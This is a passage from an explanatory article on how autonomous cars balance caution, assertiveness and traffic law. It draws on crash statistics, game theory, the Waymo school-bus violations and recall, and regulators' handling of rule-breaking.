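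Jang's data suggest the same. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, a ratio of 0.12. For crashes between two human drivers the ratio is 1, because each crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit. The low ratio could mean that driverless cars rarely hit others or that others often hit them, but the IIHS rates make the first explanation more likely.

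Abrupt braking could distort the ratio by causing others to hit the car. Jang tested for this by checking how many of the cars were stationary when someone ran into them. The share was 52% for autonomous cars and 65% for human-driven ones, which Jang takes as a sign that abrupt braking was not inflating the result. This is weak evidence, because a car that is still braking hard when it is hit isn't stationary, so more abrupt braking could itself have lowered the share.

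In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, autonomous cars had stopped in 65% of cases and human-driven vehicles in 6%. Some of the autonomous cars may have stopped sensibly because another vehicle was cutting in, and others may have stopped where other drivers didn't expect it.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared crashes in similar conditions. The odds of a rear-end crash were 0.46 times as high for autonomous vehicles as for human-driven ones, but the odds were 1.98 times as high for crashes while turning and 5.25 times as high for crashes at dawn or dusk. The data include only crashes, so these odds do not give crash rates per mile. The dawn and dusk result also looks fragile, because only 3.5% of the crashes involving automated or driver-assisted vehicles happened then, compared with 4.9% of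 human drivers' crashes.

Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that excessive caution contributes to the turning crashes, because a car that is slow to start a turn may confuse the driver behind. Jang found that, among driverless cars, crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half their usual share of the total. The studies define turning differently and cover different vehicles, so both could be right. A car that refuses most gaps should have fewer crashes with oncoming traffic but may have more with the vehicles waiting behind it.

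Abdel-Aty and Ding's data also cover people driving the same kinds of car. When the software was driving, other vehicles hit the cars from behind about 161 times and the cars hit others about 19 times, a ratio of 0.12, the same as Jang's. When a person was driving, the counts were about 91 and 48, a ratio of 0.53. Since the cars hit others only about half as often as they were hit even with people driving, some of the pattern may come from the streets they use and the care that test drivers take.

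Surprise played a part in early crashes. *Autonomous Vehicles* examined 12 of them and found that when the other driver was at fault, that driver had usually expected the autonomous car to do something else. The autonomous car was at fault in one crash, because its software wrongly predicted that someone would give way. *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found that deceleration raised the odds of a rear-end crash by 49% when the software was driving.

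Whether a low crash rate answers the critics depends on what the rate includes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits its stopped car. But to match police data on human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. The rate would not include the collision between the two drivers behind the ramp, or any delay. It can therefore show that a car is rarely involved in crashes without showing that the car is considerate.

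### If a car always yields

A car that always gives way is easy to predict, but people can take advantage of it. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analyses this as a version of the game of chicken, between a pedestrian who wants to cross and a car whose payoff is higher if it doesn't have to stop. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists the pedestrian's first.

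| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0, −3 | −1,000, −300 |
| Pedestrian waits | −5, −3 | −5, 0 |

The game has two stable outcomes. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. In both, neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. Which one happens depends on how likely the pedestrian thinks the car is to keep going. If that probability is q, stepping out is worth −1,000q on average and waiting is worth −5, so stepping out is better when

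q < 5/1,000, or 0.5%

A pedestrian can seldom be that sure a human driver will yield, because the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. If an autonomous car always notices people and always yields, q is zero and stepping out is always worthwhile. The car then loses 3 points at every encounter. Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians could cross without fear of being hit, which might make city neighbourhoods friendlier to pedestrians but would slow the cars and might put buyers off.

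To make waiting the better choice by threat alone, the car would have to keep going in more than one in 200 cases, which no regulator could accept. Other numbers in the table are easier to change. For example, a fine for stepping out would work if it took more than 5 points from the pedestrian on average, counting the times they escaped it. At 9 m/s (20 mph), a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 11 metres to stop, so stepping out any closer is dangerous even if the car always tries to yield.

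Drivers in the main lane can exploit a car on the ramp in the same way. The problem is worse with a fleet, because someone who learns how one car behaves knows how they all behave.

Evidence from real streets is mixed. Protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024 two men there stood in front of a Waymo car and pestered its passenger for a phone number while the car stayed still. Drivers may also take advantage of autonomous cars. In 2016 research by the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear, more combative drivers tended to welcome autonomous vehicles, apparently because they expected to get past them easily. This fits the simulator studies in which people yielded less readily to autonomous cars.

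By contrast, in *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and observed 67 people who encountered the apparently driverless car. Pedestrians generally crossed as usual, except when the car moved into the crossing just as they were about to use it. But the encounters were brief, so pedestrians had no chance to learn that the car would always stop. Waymo's low number of pedestrian injuries suggests that its cars cope with people who step out in front of them, but it doesn't show how many people do this.

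The public may also want self-driving cars to be identifiable, which would make them easier to exploit. In a British survey by the *Driverless Futures?* project at University College London, 87% agreed that other road users must be able to tell when a vehicle is driving itself. A label would help people to be careful around the car, but they could also use it to pick out the cars that always stop.

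### Cars that insist

Waymo has responded by making its cars more assertive. It told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that it needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. That September, police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because it had no driver.

Waymo's published totals combine all versions of its software, so they can't isolate the effect of the change. But about four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles came after January 2025, and the reduction in serious-injury crashes was larger over the whole period than in the earlier study. A large increase in such crashes would probably have shown up in the totals. Crash data can't show whether the more assertive cars reduce delays for other people or only for their own passengers.

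Tesla leaves part of the choice to the driver. The version of Full Self-Driving that it sells to car owners needs constant human supervision, so these cars are not autonomous vehicles. In autumn 2025 its speed profiles ranged from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla about Mad Max and said that the human driver remained responsible for obeying the law. The agency had already begun investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. Selectable profiles have the same weakness as a social value orientation that the owner sets. The owner saves time, but much of the risk falls on people outside the car, who have no say in the setting.

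### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By late November the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had changed its software. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars in December. The district reported further violations, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

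Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and that its cars injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers did, but accepted that they should behave better around buses. Both parts of the reply are reasonable. The rule about stopping for buses protects children who might run into the road, so cars can break it many times before a crash happens. Parents and bus drivers also rely on everyone else stopping, so the violations were a failure of social compliance as well as of law, despite the cars' good crash record at the time.

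### Hard braking and standoffs

Braking harder than necessary can injure people even without a collision. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, summarises workplace-safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained. The records list at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving among test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 2024 and 2025. Some Zoox drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, sometimes for things that were not there.

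These injuries happened in test cars with people at the wheel, so they do not belong in a comparison of driverless crash rates. Even for driverless cars, such a comparison would miss injuries from hard braking if nothing hit the car. Some of the braking was justified. One Waymo test driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path, and most people would want it to brake then. Braking for an object that does not exist is not justified, and it can also surprise the driver behind.

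As robotaxis become more common, they also have to deal with each other. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) reports that passers-by filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab facing one another in October 2026. Herger thinks robotaxis trained to handle erratic people are now meeting machines that are erratic in other ways, but gives no cause for this standoff. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes another standoff, which a passenger photographed in Austin in early November. The passenger said a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab, which had a second Waymo waiting behind it.

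The Austin standoff apparently began with a wrong turn rather than with two cars being too polite, but it shows how hard it can be for cautious cars to get out of each other's way. If two identical cars are waiting for each other and each moves with probability one half at each attempt, exactly one will go in half of the attempts. In a quarter, both start and have to stop again, which is what people find so confusing at four-way stops. A shared rule about who reverses or goes first would settle it immediately, but competing companies would have to agree on it.

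### Breaking a rule to fit in

In 2018 the Law Commissions asked the British public whether a self-driving car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge forward through pedestrians. The answer should depend on the reason for doing so.

Breaking a rule is easiest to justify when it prevents harm. Few people would want a car to stay behind a solid line if crossing into an empty lane would avoid hitting a child. Developers can allow for this by ranking the rule against collisions above the rule about lane markings. The main difficulty is determining correctly that a child is in the way and that the other lane is empty.

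Breaking a rule to keep traffic moving is more controversial, and speeding is the usual example. In 2014 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the limit by up to 10 mph when surrounding traffic was speeding, because driving more slowly could be dangerous. Waymo now says it designs its cars to follow the limit. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Eric Teoh of IIHS said of Waymo's cars, "to our knowledge, they don't speed".

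The argument for matching traffic is that differences in speed create conflicts. If the limit on the main road is 20 m/s and traffic is doing 24, a car that merges at the limit 40 metres ahead of a human driver gives that driver ten seconds to slow down or change lanes. A 1964 American study by Solomon found that people driving well below or well above the average speed crashed more often. Critics replied that many of the slow vehicles had been turning or stopping. In 1997, Kloeden and colleagues in Australia studied only cars travelling freely on roads with a 60 km/h limit. They found no extra risk for slower drivers, but the risk of an injury crash doubled with every 5 km/h above the limit.

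Speed also makes any crash worse. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 33 metres to stop from 20 m/s and 48 metres from 24 m/s. If two cars start braking from these speeds at the same point and the slower one just stops before an obstacle, the faster one hits it at about 13.3 m/s (48 km/h).

Waymo's record adds modest support for obeying the speed limit. Its cars obey the limit among human drivers who often speed, yet those drivers rear-end them no more often than they rear-end each other. This evidence comes from city streets, many of them slow, while the argument for matching traffic is strongest where speeds are high and a car has to join a moving lane. Until someone publishes freeway results, it remains unclear whether a car should keep to the limit when merging from an on-ramp. The car can at least reduce the conflict between obeying the limit and matching traffic by reaching the limit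 early and choosing a longer gap.

Crossing a solid line to pass an obstruction seems more defensible. When a delivery lorry blocks the lane, a car waiting behind it may hold up the whole street. The law sometimes allows crossing, as in rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code, which lets drivers cross a solid white line in the middle of the road to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe. Where the law makes no exception, supporters can still argue that competent drivers do it every day and that everyone behind benefits.

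Opponents can answer that road engineers often paint solid lines where drivers cannot see far enough ahead. A fleet also repeats its decisions far more often than any person does. If one such pass in 100,000 ended in a head-on crash, a driver who did it once a week for 50 years would have a 2.6% chance of crashing. A fleet that did it 1,000 times a day would average a crash every 100 days. A risk that looks negligible to an experienced driver may therefore be unacceptable for a company to adopt as policy.

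Convenience is the weakest reason to break a rule, because it benefits the passenger or the company and burdens others. San Francisco gave Waymo's cars 589 parking tickets in 2024, for offences such as blocking traffic and stopping in restricted areas. Human taxi drivers also stop where they shouldn't, so the cars were fitting in, but in a way that other road users resent. It is not always clear whether an illegal stop is merely convenient or also helps traffic flow. A car that pulls over illegally to let a passenger out may block a lane for 30 seconds, or may avoid adding to traffic by circling the block.

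### How regulators treat violations

American regulators have not accepted common human practice as an excuse. An earlier version of Tesla's supervised driving software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if it detected nobody nearby, as many human drivers do. After meeting with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in February 2022 to remove the feature. In December 2025 Zoox recalled its software because its cars sometimes crossed the centre line near junctions, another common human habit.

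A recall suits a fault that every car shares, but not a single illegal turn. From July 2026, a California law lets police send a company a notice when its autonomous car breaks a traffic rule, which fills the gap the officers in San Bruno ran into. Under Britain's draft principles, cars should follow traffic law, and *Automated vehicles* suggests the regulator might also consider the principles when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction.

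The public seems to want automated vehicles to obey the law and also to drive smoothly around others. People and organisations that answered the British government's call for evidence described careful and competent driving as obeying all traffic laws, driving predictably, avoiding harsh braking and interacting well with other road users. These aims conflict when everyone else is speeding or a lorry is blocking the lane. Legislators can remove some of the conflicts by writing exceptions into law, as in rule 129. Other road users can then expect the manoeuvre, and the company does not have to decide which laws its cars may break.
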